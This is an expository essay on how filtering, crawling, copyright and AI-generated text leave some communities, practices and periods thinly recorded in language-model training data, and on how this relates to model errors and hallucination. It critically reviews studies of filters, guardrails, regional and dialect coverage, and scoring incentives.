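Its filters also predate corpora such as FineWeb-Edu. FineWeb-Edu's developers had a language model rate the educational value of half a million snippets from 0 to 5, then trained a smaller program to imitate those ratings across the rest of FineWeb. They kept text that scored at least 3. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that only 9.7% of FineWeb's text since 2022 meets that threshold. The woman's post would probably score below it, though a developer who mixes FineWeb-Edu with other sources may still pick up the post elsewhere.

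Quality filters deserve more attention in arguments about whose voices training data lacks, because they remove far more text than toxicity filters do. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) tested seven filters on samples from an August 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. They compared text naming people listed in Wikidata, a free database linked to Wikipedia, across four groups: Western men, Western women, and men and women with origins in formerly colonised countries or in related minorities, such as African-Americans. Three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1% of the text about any group. A list of sexual words removed between 1.6% and 4.2%, depending on the group. A classifier that compared text with Wikipedia removed 11% to 17%, and one that compared it with web pages popular on Reddit removed 33% to 45%.

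The two kinds of filter also had opposite effects by gender. The list of sexual words removed 4.2% of the text about Western women and 2.3% of the text about Western men, while the Reddit-based quality filter removed 33.1% and 44.6%, respectively. If a developer applied both filters and they acted independently, about 64% of the text about these women would remain, compared with 54% of the text about these men. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering affects women most. This fairly describes the word lists and toxicity classifiers, but not the whole pipeline. Their figures also cover only people prominent enough for Wikidata, which excludes most people who write about their own lives.

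### Toxicity filters and the case for them

Developers have good reasons to remove some of what a crawler collects. Common Crawl deliberately leaves hate speech in its archive so that researchers can study it, and expects users to do their own cleaning. Sites with adult themes made up 20.3% of the thousand most visited websites and 3.7% of the top million in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) criticise current filters but cite research showing that filtering out toxic text makes a model less likely to produce unsafe text. Members of groups targeted by hate speech have more reason than most to want that. The same research found that filtering also lowers some benchmark scores and makes a model worse at recognising toxicity.

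The simplest toxicity filter is a word list such as C4's, whose mostly sexual terms came originally from the image company Shutterstock. A single match removes the whole page, so long accounts are at greater risk than short ones. If each sentence independently had a 2% chance of containing a listed word, a one-sentence page would have a 98% chance of being kept and a 40-sentence page a 45% chance. In practice, listed words cluster on certain pages, so actual losses are smaller, but a full account is still more likely to be removed than a passing mention.

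Other developers use classifiers similar to those on social media platforms. Perspective, the tool that marked African-American English as toxic, later helped filter the training data of Gopher and Gemini, according to Stranisci and Hardmeier. In their test, it removed only 0.11% to 0.13% of the text about each of the four groups. This is reassuring about mentions of those groups, but it doesn't establish how Perspective treats text written in a particular dialect.

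### An audit of filters and guardrails

Stranisci, Pranav and their co-authors made the broadest comparison so far between filters and the guardrails that act only once an assistant is in use. They searched 102,727 English documents from the same August 2024 snapshot for sentences that mention gender or nationality, or that name people whose gender and birthplace are listed in Wikidata.

They tested four filters: the Shutterstock list, the Hatebase list of slurs, the Dolma corpus's toxicity classifier, and HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from communities that Reddit had banned for abuse. The three guardrails were Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, from a research benchmark. Below, "cisgender" describes people whose gender matches the one recorded at birth.

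| System | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged | Mentions of men flagged | Mentions of women flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
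| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The Shutterstock list and all three guardrails flagged transgender mentions about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as cisgender ones, and women more often than men. The other three filters made little distinction, and Hatebase flagged transgender mentions less often because its slurs mostly target other groups. The paper's conclusion that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalised groups is therefore too broad. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard also agreed fairly often with the Shutterstock list, which suggests that the pattern comes partly from sexual vocabulary and not only from mentions of identity.

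According to the paper, these percentages come from sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so they do not mean that filters delete three-quarters of all mentions of transgender people. The figures do not quite fit this description, because the four filters' rates would then have to add up to at least 100%, and for cisgender mentions they add up to 77.3%. But flagged sentences were very probably heavily over-represented in the text the researchers used. The Shutterstock list flagged 48.5% of cisgender mentions here, compared with no more than 4.2% of the text about any group in Stranisci and Hardmeier's unselected samples from the same snapshot.

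This affects comparisons between groups as well as the totals. If filters caught equal shares of two groups' sentences, but mostly for sexual words in one group and slurs in the other, the Shutterstock list would appear to remove a much larger share of the first group's flagged sentences. The gap between women and men has some independent support, because the list also removed more text about women from the unselected samples. That earlier study compared only men and women, so it can't be used to check the result for transgender mentions.

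The highest flagging rates in the audit are for Central America, which includes Mexico in the United Nations' scheme. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences that mention the region or its people, compared with 26.2% for the other regions combined. The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of the Central America sentences. The paper does not report how many sentences or documents these figures are based on, but Hatebase's rate of 0.2% is possible only with at least 400 sentences.

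But 400 sentences can come from a few pages. When a list of sexual words matches nearly every sentence about a region, the sentences are more likely to be repeated text from a few pornographic or dating sites than ordinary writing about Guatemala. The paper's confidence intervals for these rates treat each sentence as independent, which would make a result from a few repetitive pages look more certain than it is. Until someone counts the documents these sentences came from, the figure is poor evidence that filters remove Central Americans' experiences.

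For the audit, two linguistics students on an internship also read 500 of the sentences and weighed the harm of keeping each one against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. They wanted to keep 76 sentences for their practical information, including one on how to examine a wart, which the Dolma classifier had flagged, and another 16 as first-person testimony, the category the woman's post would belong to.

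Judgements from two students can show that a sensible person might often overrule these systems, but not how often people in general would. The students agreed on 85% of their judgements, which is moderate agreement after correcting for chance. The 88.5% figure also can't be generalised to all flagged text, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed. Some of the students' choices look arbitrary. They marked one advertisement for sexual services for removal because it treated sex workers as commodities, but kept another because sex workers might feel unrepresented without it.

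The audit counted mentions, but nobody knows who wrote the sentences, so the count doesn't show how many first-hand accounts were lost. For example, removing an insult to a transgender woman doesn't remove her own account of her experience. *AboutMe* has good information about authors but none about their gender. No study has yet measured how much first-person writing by transgender people, or by people describing racism, the filters remove.

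Guardrails are a separate problem. If the woman tells an assistant what happened to her son, a guardrail may block her message because of the slur, regardless of what the model learned in training. The audit gave each guardrail single sentences as though a user had typed them. Among 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, the guardrails marked between 1.5% and 4.2% as unsafe, and Llama Guard did so mostly for reasons of privacy or intellectual property. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) describes an earlier audit in which OpenAI's moderation system flagged many summaries of television episodes, including some from shows rated suitable for children with parental guidance. Blocking a message is a refusal, though, and isn't evidence that the model would deny the experience it describes.

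### What developers disclose

Outsiders can study filters only when developers describe them, and those descriptions have become less useful. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets. The developers of early models such as BERT relied on Wikipedia and books and hardly considered harmful text. C4's developers then published both a filtered and an unfiltered version, so others could check what the word list had removed. By 2024 most developers disclosed much less. In the reviewed reports on Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, developers did not mention how they filtered harmful text from training data, and Google described its filtering for Gemma in a few general sentences.

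Some developers also began using alternatives to removal. Meta's team marked toxic text in the data for Llama 3 instead of deleting it, and used the marks at a later stage. All these models are now at least two generations old, so the survey can't show what the companies do today. Open projects still publish more about their data. The report on the LLM-jp-4 models, for example, gives its sources and their sizes. With C4, the woman could search both versions and learn whether the word list had removed her post. For Gemini, the survey found only a statement that its developers remove harmful content "based on our policies".

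## Which communities, practices and periods are thinly recorded?

No corpus comes with a list of its authors, so researchers estimate who and what it covers from clues such as a page's address, its language or dialect, and the date of the crawl. They can use these clues to count pages in Javanese or from Bolivian sites, but not pages by women who delivered babies at home. The evidence is therefore strongest for communities, weaker for periods and mostly indirect for practices.

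### Regions

In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to assign a country to each of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb (English) and FineWeb-2 (other languages), using only web addresses. They counted an address ending in .jp towards Japan and one containing /uk/ towards Britain. They did not count endings such as .tv and .ai towards any country, because companies all over the world use them. For many sites, they also consulted a table of likely countries that they had compiled from Common Crawl records.

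With this method, Al Ghussin and colleagues could assign a country to only 25.6% of the documents. The rest could easily include a Malawian nurse's blog on a .com address. Even a successful label describes the address, not the author. When they checked a sample of their most confident labels, the country matched the one declared in the page's own code 41% of the time and the server's location 22% of the time. They advise against using the weaker labels for claims about people or communities.

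Still, some regions have more than a hundred times as many documents as others, and labelling errors are unlikely to explain a difference that large. The table gives the document counts for five regions.

| Region | English documents | Documents in the region's other main languages | Share of the region's documents in those languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oceania | 719 million | 0.3 million | under 1% |
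| Caribbean | 66.5 million | 3.6 million | 5% |
| Middle Africa | 20.5 million | 1.6 million | 5% |
| Central America | 18.8 million | 33.9 million | 60% |
| Central Asia | 4.7 million | 15.7 million | 76% |

Middle Africa, the United Nations region that includes Chad, Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, has roughly four times as many people as Oceania. But Oceania has well over a hundred times as many English documents per person.

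Al Ghussin and colleagues divided the world into 19 regions and culture into 14 categories, such as knowledge, norms and dialects. They counted a combination as covered if at least 50 documents belonged to it, and all 266 combinations passed when they used the whole corpus. An earlier version of the study had seemed to show worse gaps, including a blank Caribbean, because it used a sample that cut the English text by a factor of about 50 and kept all the text in other languages. Few researchers can process 30 billion documents, so others who audit a sample could make the same mistake.

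Fifty documents is a very low threshold, though, and English pages filled the gaps in the Caribbean. Most people there speak Spanish, Haitian Creole or French, yet the region's main languages other than English supply only 5% of its documents. Some of the English pages are presumably by Jamaicans and Trinidadians and others by hotel chains, but an address does not show which are which.

Many of the smaller totals also depend on very few websites. Al Ghussin and colleagues use "locale" for a combination of language and country, such as Arabic in Egypt. In 34% of the locales they studied closely, more than half the documents came from a single site. These include 83 locales, 1.4% of the total, in which every document came from one site, typically a multilingual portal or a content farm full of machine translations. A country can therefore appear in the counts even if no one who lives there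 wrote any of the text.

Chichewa in Malawi had the fewest documents, 546, compared with 1.33 billion for English in Britain. The documents with no country assigned may include more Chichewa text, but only a very large amount would change the comparison.

The same study examined the cultural coverage of 277 benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. For 56 of the 266 combinations of region and category, the corpus had text but no benchmark existed. Of the 14 categories, 11 had no benchmark in the Caribbean, 10 in Central America, 7 in Central Asia and 6 in Middle Africa. The corpus has three million documents for Bosnian in Bosnia, but no benchmark is aimed at the region. A model could do badly on such places without this showing in any published score.

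The cultural categories are unreliable. Two people sorted 100 topics into them and agreed only slightly better than chance on many of the choices. The automatic labels matched their consensus for only 22% of topics. When Al Ghussin and colleagues simulated errors at that rate, every region still passed the 50-document threshold in every category. So the regional totals are much more reliable than any claim about which parts of a culture the web covers.

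### Countries and languages

Researchers also prepare smaller datasets for particular tasks, such as translation or answering questions, and these influence what developers test and improve. *AtlasNLP* (Nwatu, Amare and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 13,462 of these datasets from papers in the main archive of computational linguistics. It found explicit evidence of which country's people or texts a dataset represents for only 2,447. Of the world's 197 countries, 39 had no dataset in this smaller group and 121 had ten or fewer. Five countries (the United States, China, India, the United Kingdom and Germany) accounted for 36% of the links between datasets and countries.

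Datasets about a country often come from outsiders. In 39 of the 62 countries with enough data to judge, most datasets came from teams with no institution in the country. A Nigerian institution took part in 22% of the datasets about Nigeria, and an Egyptian one in 11% of those about Egypt, while the figure for China was 75%. Nwatu and colleagues recorded where institutions are, not where researchers come from, so a Nigerian linguist working in Michigan counts as an outsider. Researchers in a country with no datasets in the catalogue may also have released some elsewhere.

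A dataset's language is a poor guide to which countries it covers. About 69% of the country links among Portuguese-language datasets are to Brazil and Portugal, so a developer who adds Portuguese data may add little about Mozambique.

Many languages barely appear online. In *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, Khanna and Li (2025) scored 7,613 languages on two measures. The first combines the number of first-language speakers with how securely the language passes to children and how much institutions support it. The second combines the language's presence in Common Crawl, Wikipedia, language archives and a large online library of datasets and models. In their example, Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but little online presence, while Icelandic has about 320,000 speakers and a large online presence.

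Khanna and Li report that 27% of languages, about 2,000, are above the median for strength offline and below it for presence online, and that only 6% are the other way round. Those figures can't both be right as described, because a median leaves half the languages on each side, so the two mismatched groups would have to be about the same size. The dividing lines must have been somewhere other than the medians, and the 27% depends on where. The paper also describes these languages as having millions of speakers, which is too broad, since only a few hundred languages have even one million. The figure of 2,000 "invisible giants" is therefore unreliable, though the divergence between Javanese and Icelandic doesn't depend on any of this.

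The scores leave out private messages, where speakers may use these languages constantly. This makes little difference for training data, because a public crawler can't collect private messages either.

### African American Language

A community can also be thinly recorded inside a well-recorded country. African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English with its own grammar, which many but not all African Americans speak. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, ran a dialect classifier over 12 English pretraining corpora. They found AAL in 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in each corpus except FineWeb-Edu, where the share was 0.0009%. They used FineWeb-Edu as a baseline because it favours educational text.

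The classifier makes many mistakes. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the texts it had picked out of C4. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts scored as 50% to 60% likely to be AAL, but in only 23% of those scored above 90%, where the classifier should have been most reliable. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

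The readers thought that 51% of the texts from the filtered version of C4 that did contain such features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of these didn't seem to have been written by a human, although C4 dates from 2019, before chat assistants existed. Others were companies' social media posts that used the dialect to sell something. In a separate check, about 12% of the documents that the classifier had picked out overlapped with hip hop lyrics. Lyrics are part of Black culture, but they differ from how most people talk to a doctor or an assistant.

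These errors suggest that the true share of natural AAL is even smaller than the percentages. The AAL documents in one sample were also about a third shorter than those in mainstream English, so AAL probably makes up a smaller share of the text than of the documents. But the classifier could have missed some AAL, because it learned from tweets and may not recognise the dialect in longer or more formal writing. Nobody knows what share to expect, because the corpora draw on the whole English-speaking world and many people who speak AAL at home write in standard English on a website. Their experiences can reach a corpus without their dialect, so the 0.007% figure measures how people write rather than how much Black Americans have contributed.

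### Practices that leave little text

None of these audits sorts text by practice, or separates accounts by people who do something from accounts by people who watch them. Khanna and Li suggest extending their comparison to traditional medicine, land management and oral history, but say nobody has yet tested whether it works there. The rest of this section is therefore mostly inference from how accounts come to be recorded, with a few documented cases.

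Speech is the best documented of the thinly recorded practices. When Deas and colleagues ran 16 filters on three kinds of African American Language, 11 were more likely to keep transcripts of conversations than tweets or song lyrics, but such transcripts are scarce online. They conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters. If that is true of other spoken traditions, loosening every filter could still recover very little of them.

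Skills that people learn by hand also tend to leave little text. The midwife could show an apprentice how warm the water in the basin should be by having her put her hand in it, so she had no need to describe it in writing for someone who wasn't there. Craftspeople today post photographs and videos, which add little more than a caption to a text corpus. This may be part of why the quality filters that Lucy and colleagues tested removed so many jewellery designers' pages.

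Domestic routines go unwritten because everyone nearby already knows them. A family has no reason to describe how it does the washing until an inspector visits, a child moves away or a machine replaces the old method. The surviving accounts tend to come from advice manuals and reports of official visits, which were usually written to change what people did. A model trained on them would describe the recommended way to wash a baby in 1955 more accurately than the usual way. This is plausible, and historians of the home have long complained of similar problems, but nobody has measured it in a corpus.

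The record of private and stigmatised practices is more mixed. Posts in a closed group where women discuss miscarriage would never reach a corpus, and developers commonly remove adult pages from what a crawler collects, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). But people can write anonymously on the open web, and some describe debts, affairs and drug use there in more detail than a typical diary from 1950. Whether a practice is missing depends less on stigma than on whether people can write about it publicly and anonymously, and whether the platform leaves their posts up.

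The people who punish illegal practices often keep the fullest records of them. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, included the proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, in a historical corpus partly to capture spoken language. The proceedings preserve the words of thieves, servants and pawnbrokers, but defendants were trying to avoid prison or execution and had little reason to explain how pickpocketing was done.

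Institutions sometimes collect many first-hand accounts through public inquiries and oral history projects, and many publish them as long PDFs. Web crawls can lose much of the text in these files. Foppiano (2026), in *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, studied 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 crawl. Common Crawl had cut off every file above a size limit, which affected 23% of the documents but 63% of the text, because 3% of the documents held half the text. Two widely used programs recovered only 1.4% and 11.4% of the text in the truncated files. Common Crawl raised the limit in March 2025, but files holding 30% of the text would still exceed the new limit. It is unknown how much of this text is testimony.

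### The loss of older web pages

Corpora record when a crawler fetched a page, which may be long after someone wrote it. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) examines three widely used corpora, FineWeb-Edu, DCLM and Nemotron-CC, which all begin with crawls from 2013. A page crawled that year could contain a sermon from 1850. The number of sites in a corpus also depends on how many the crawler visits. When Common Crawl began to visit many more sites in 2017, the number of distinct sites doubled in one corpus and tripled in the other two.

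C4 also tilts towards the recent past, with most of its documents having appeared after 2011, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The web grew enormously in those years, but older pages had also had longer to disappear. *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that 38% of the pages that existed in 2013 were inaccessible by October 2023. Its author came to the subject through the website of a Pakistani embassy school in Tehran, and built a program to save the site's pages and photographs so that later pupils would not lose them as his generation had.

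Other estimates of loss are much higher. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) uses 15 crawls of German university websites from 2013 to 2021, and estimates that about 27% of addresses drop out each year. At that rate, only about 4% would remain after ten years, compared with 62% in Pew's study. The two studies measure different things, and a university that redesigns its site can change thousands of addresses without deleting any content. Even so, each crawl caught only an estimated 46% of the pages it could have reached, so a page that stayed up briefly had a good chance of being missed.

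Web archives save some of the pages that disappear. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) describes an early test of dead links in scholarly works from the early 2000s, in which the best archive, the Wayback Machine, could supply about 53% of the missing pages. Common Crawl began in 2008, so a teenager's home page that vanished in 2003 can be in a corpus only if another archive saved it and a developer searched that archive.

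Text from one period is also an imperfect substitute for text from another. Thomas and colleagues trained a separate small model on each year of web crawls and tested it on all the others. For each test year, they subtracted the error of the model trained on that year from the errors of the other models. The difference grew steadily with the gap between training and test years, and grew faster when the training year was the earlier one. A gap of several decades probably has a larger effect than a gap of a few years, though these experiments cannot show how much larger.

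### Copyright and the twentieth century

Books could fill in the record from before the web, but mainly for the older decades. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) prepared a collection of 1,075,899 volumes that Google had scanned from Harvard's library. About 60% date from 1820 to 1920, a third have no usable date, and only about 7% have a date outside that century. The team released the 983,004 volumes it believed to be in the public domain, about 242 billion tokens, and held back the rest.

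In the United States, copyright on a book published in this period generally lasts 95 years, so in 2026 anyone can freely reuse books from before 1931. An open project can use relatively little from the roughly sixty years between those books and the first web pages. The midwife worked in those years, which also include the Depression, decolonisation and most of the Cold War.

The gap is smaller for some developers, because a company can license or buy later books, though outsiders usually can't tell how many it has. The web also has plenty of later writing about the 1950s, but less writing from the 1950s, by people who did not yet know how things would turn out or which of their habits would one day look strange.

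### What surviving print contains

Historical language models make these limits easy to see, because their developers restrict them to old text. Luo and colleagues trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on English text from 1700 to 1913 because they wanted a model that could not use hindsight. When they later taught it to follow instructions, they allowed answers to contain only words from an old source passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou".

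To test the cutoff, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned, per byte of text, to descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The probability was lower for events after 1913, while an ordinary modern model showed little change across the centuries, so the model's knowledge did follow the dates of its corpus.

The corpus contains about 54 billion tokens, and 97.7% of them come from the Harvard collection. Luo and colleagues added other sources for variety, but parliamentary debates make up only 0.36% of the corpus and the Old Bailey proceedings 0.07%. The historical dialogues come to 670,000 tokens and the pamphlets to about 80,000, roughly the length of a short novel. Most of the text comes from the nineteenth century, so the eighteenth is thinly covered even though the corpus is labelled "1700 to 1913".

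The collection's million books cover a great deal, including memoirs and travellers' accounts by people of modest means. But it contains only books that someone wrote, a publisher printed, Harvard acquired and Google scanned. A nineteenth-century village midwife is more likely to be described as a problem in a doctor's textbook than to have written a book in the collection.

A Polish project also depends on a single institution. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a corpus of 3.1 billion words from before 1918, four-fifths of which come from the Jagiellonian Library in Kraków. Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided Poland, and Kraków was in the Austrian part, so most of the text comes from Austria-Hungary. According to the paper, any region or kind of writing the library under-collected is equally under-represented in the corpus.

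The developers of talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model whose training text stops at the end of 1930, have disclosed much less. They list books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law, but haven't released the data. One of them, David Duvenaud, said in an interview that they chose 1930 because it was the latest date with "almost zero legal headaches".

In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, Polay, Farr and Jack object that talkie speaks for the past "in the voice of its narrowest slice". They argue that much of the past never reached print, that much of what did is not yet digital, and that most handwritten documents online have no transcription. When they asked talkie whether it would let a Black professor teach its child, it answered no and defended segregation. Nothing on the screen showed a casual user that many people in 1930, including Black parents and teachers,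 would have answered differently.

Five months before the release, Farr asked two of the developers about what the corpus would leave out, and found them only vaguely interested. The developers could reply that they built talkie to study forecasting, and that a model cleaned of its sources' prejudices would be a worse guide to those sources. That is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but a weaker defence of presenting talkie to the public as a language model "from 1930".

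Polay and colleagues infer that white, male and elite writers dominate the corpus, but nobody can check this without the data. They are probably right about books and journals. Newspapers and court cases would include a wider range of people, although mostly in the words of reporters and judges. Luo and colleagues cite talkie's developers on a different flaw. The model can name the US president of 1936, so some later text must have got into the corpus, perhaps in a modern preface or a librarian's note.

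### AI-written pages

The most recent years have plenty of text, but people are writing a shrinking share of it. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimated the rate of false alarms from pages that predate ChatGPT and corrected for it. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year until January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

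The increase is greatest in the places where ordinary people publish. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how well other sites link to them. The least-linked 90% are mostly small businesses, local groups and personal pages, including a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages on these sites, compared with 11.6% on the best-connected sites and about 6% on government and university pages (.gov and .edu). The share was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English, though the second figure is less certain because it comes from only one detector.

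AI text also gets through developers' filters. Thomas and colleagues found that its estimated share of FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC was flat until ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and then rose sharply.

As the share of AI text rises, first-hand accounts make up a smaller part of whatever a crawler collects, though people may be writing as much as before while AI adds pages. The measure also includes pages that a person wrote and an assistant polished. If the old woman's granddaughter asked a chatbot to tidy up her blog post about the basin, the post could count as AI text even if every fact in it came from her grandmother. The percentages would not distinguish it from an advertisement that a model had made up entirely.

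## What do models say about people and events with thin records?

Language models make more mistakes about subjects that few people have written about, and they state those mistakes as confidently as their correct answers. Researchers have shown this most clearly for short facts such as birthplaces. They know less about how models describe historical events, and least about whether people who have had an experience would find a model's description of it accurate.

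### How often a fact appears

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the documents in open corpora that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when its corpus had about ten such documents, and more than 55% when it had about 10,000.

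The count was crude, since only a third of the 300 matching documents the researchers sampled and read contained enough information to answer the question. Rare questions might also have been harder in some other way, so the researchers tested how well people answered a similar set of questions with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. Reading an answer is easier than recalling it, but the result makes it unlikely that the rare questions were simply confusing.

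Kandpal and colleagues also tested for causation. They trained one model on the corpus C4 and another on C4 without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions, which made up about 30% of the corpus. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few to begin with.

Collecting more web text may not help much with rare subjects. The researchers ranked the trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five corpora, and the rankings were very similar, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A subject that one corpus covers thinly is therefore likely to have thin coverage in the others, even when different teams collected them.

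Larger models recall more from the same amount of text. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. Some topics had millions of published works and others fewer than 50. Software checked each reference against library databases and scored it from 0 (invented) to 1 (correct in every detail). For the 16 models in their main analysis, the researchers fitted this formula:

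quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters in the model and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. The S-shaped function σ keeps the result between 0 and 1, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. Because P and S enter as logarithms, going from 100 works to 1,000 raises the input to σ as much as going from 100,000 to a million. In a straight-line approximation, ten times as many works on a topic raised the score by about 0.08. In Meta's Llama family, ten times as many parameters raised it by about 0.22.

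The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in scores across the 16 models. Smith and colleagues suggest that a model holds more concepts than it can keep separate, so they interfere with one another. Repetition, they think, strengthens a concept's signal, and a larger model has less interference. Their data fit this explanation but don't rule out others. A topic with more works also has more distinct references to recall, so S does not measure repetition alone. Every topic in the study also had at least some published works, unlike the midwife's basin.

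### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

A wrong answer does not prove that a fact was missing from the training data. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to try to separate facts a model never stored from facts it stored but could not retrieve. To test storage, they gave the model the original passage up to the point where the fact appears, then either let it continue the text or asked about the fact. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the passage, in both directions, such as where the band Oasis played its first show and which band first played at the Boardwalk club. A model counted as knowing a fact only if it answered every version correctly more than half the time.

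GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results for the most-viewed and least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages. "Reasoning" here means the model produces intermediate text before it answers.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Most-viewed pages | Least-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |
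| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | about 96% | about 83% |

Popular and obscure facts therefore differed mostly in how well the model could recall them. A model that cannot answer "How did village midwives revive babies?" may still have learned from a page about the basin. The old woman's description might even help the model recall what it learned. But the passages that worked so well in the experiment used the source's exact words, and she would be using her own.

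Every fact in this test also had a Wikipedia page behind it. Even a little-read Wikipedia page is a much better record than most people leave, so the 95% figure does not mean that these models have stored nearly everything about ordinary life.

### Facts that appear only once

Some errors would remain even if every sentence in a corpus were true. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, reached this conclusion with a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. The Good-Turing method estimates how much a sample has missed:

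unseen share ≈ number of items seen exactly once ÷ number of observations

Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 2,000 are about people who appear only once, and the other 8,000 are about 1,000 better-known people. The estimate is 2,000 ÷ 10,000, or 20%, which means that about one in five further statements from the same sources would concern a person whose birthday is not yet in the corpus.

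A statement picked at random from the 10,000 has a 20% chance of being the only one about that person. If it is, the person would be new to anyone who had seen only the other 9,999 statements. Two-thirds of the 3,000 people appear only once, but the chance is 20% because the calculation divides those 2,000 people by the number of statements, not the number of people.

A model cannot work out the missing birthdays, because nothing else about a person predicts the date. But pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, meaning that its probabilities match how often things occur in its training text. A well-calibrated model should therefore give about 20% of its probability to birthdays it has never seen. Only one of the 365 possible dates is right for each person, so nearly all of that 20% goes to errors.

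Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, extend the argument to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They contrast this with the capitals of countries, which appear often and which models rarely get wrong.

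Their 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gives an exact form of the bound, which holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of facts seen once, E is the number of wrong answers available for each question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is about 0.90, so the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. With 100 million examples and the same 20% share, the bound is about 18% minus δ. The simple rule is therefore a reasonable guide for a very large corpus, but in an example as small as the one above it only illustrates the idea.

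In simulations reported in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found that errors rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared once in the training data. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the model less well calibrated but reduced errors, in some cases by half. So the floor does not apply to all language models, and a developer can get below it by giving up some calibration.

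The Good-Turing estimate predicts what more text from the same sources would contain, so it does not measure how much human experience is missing from a corpus. If nobody in the village ever writes about the basin, more text from those sources won't mention it. The method also assumes that observations are independent. The health inspector's remark about the midwife's insanitary habits and the three histories that quote it would count as four observations, although only one person had visited her. By this measure, the inspector's opinion would be less prone to error than anything a single villager wrote.

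The argument also works best for arbitrary facts. A model that has read about many home births could correctly guess that somebody boiled water, but it would be much less likely to guess that this midwife put the afterbirth in the basin.

### Why a model guesses instead of saying it does not know

Training after pretraining can teach a model to abstain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that because models can abstain, hallucinations (confident false statements) are not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist largely because of how developers test models.

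Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of getting a birthday right has an expected score of 0.1 if it guesses and 0 if it abstains, so guessing always gives the higher expected score. In the preprint's review of ten widely used benchmarks, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

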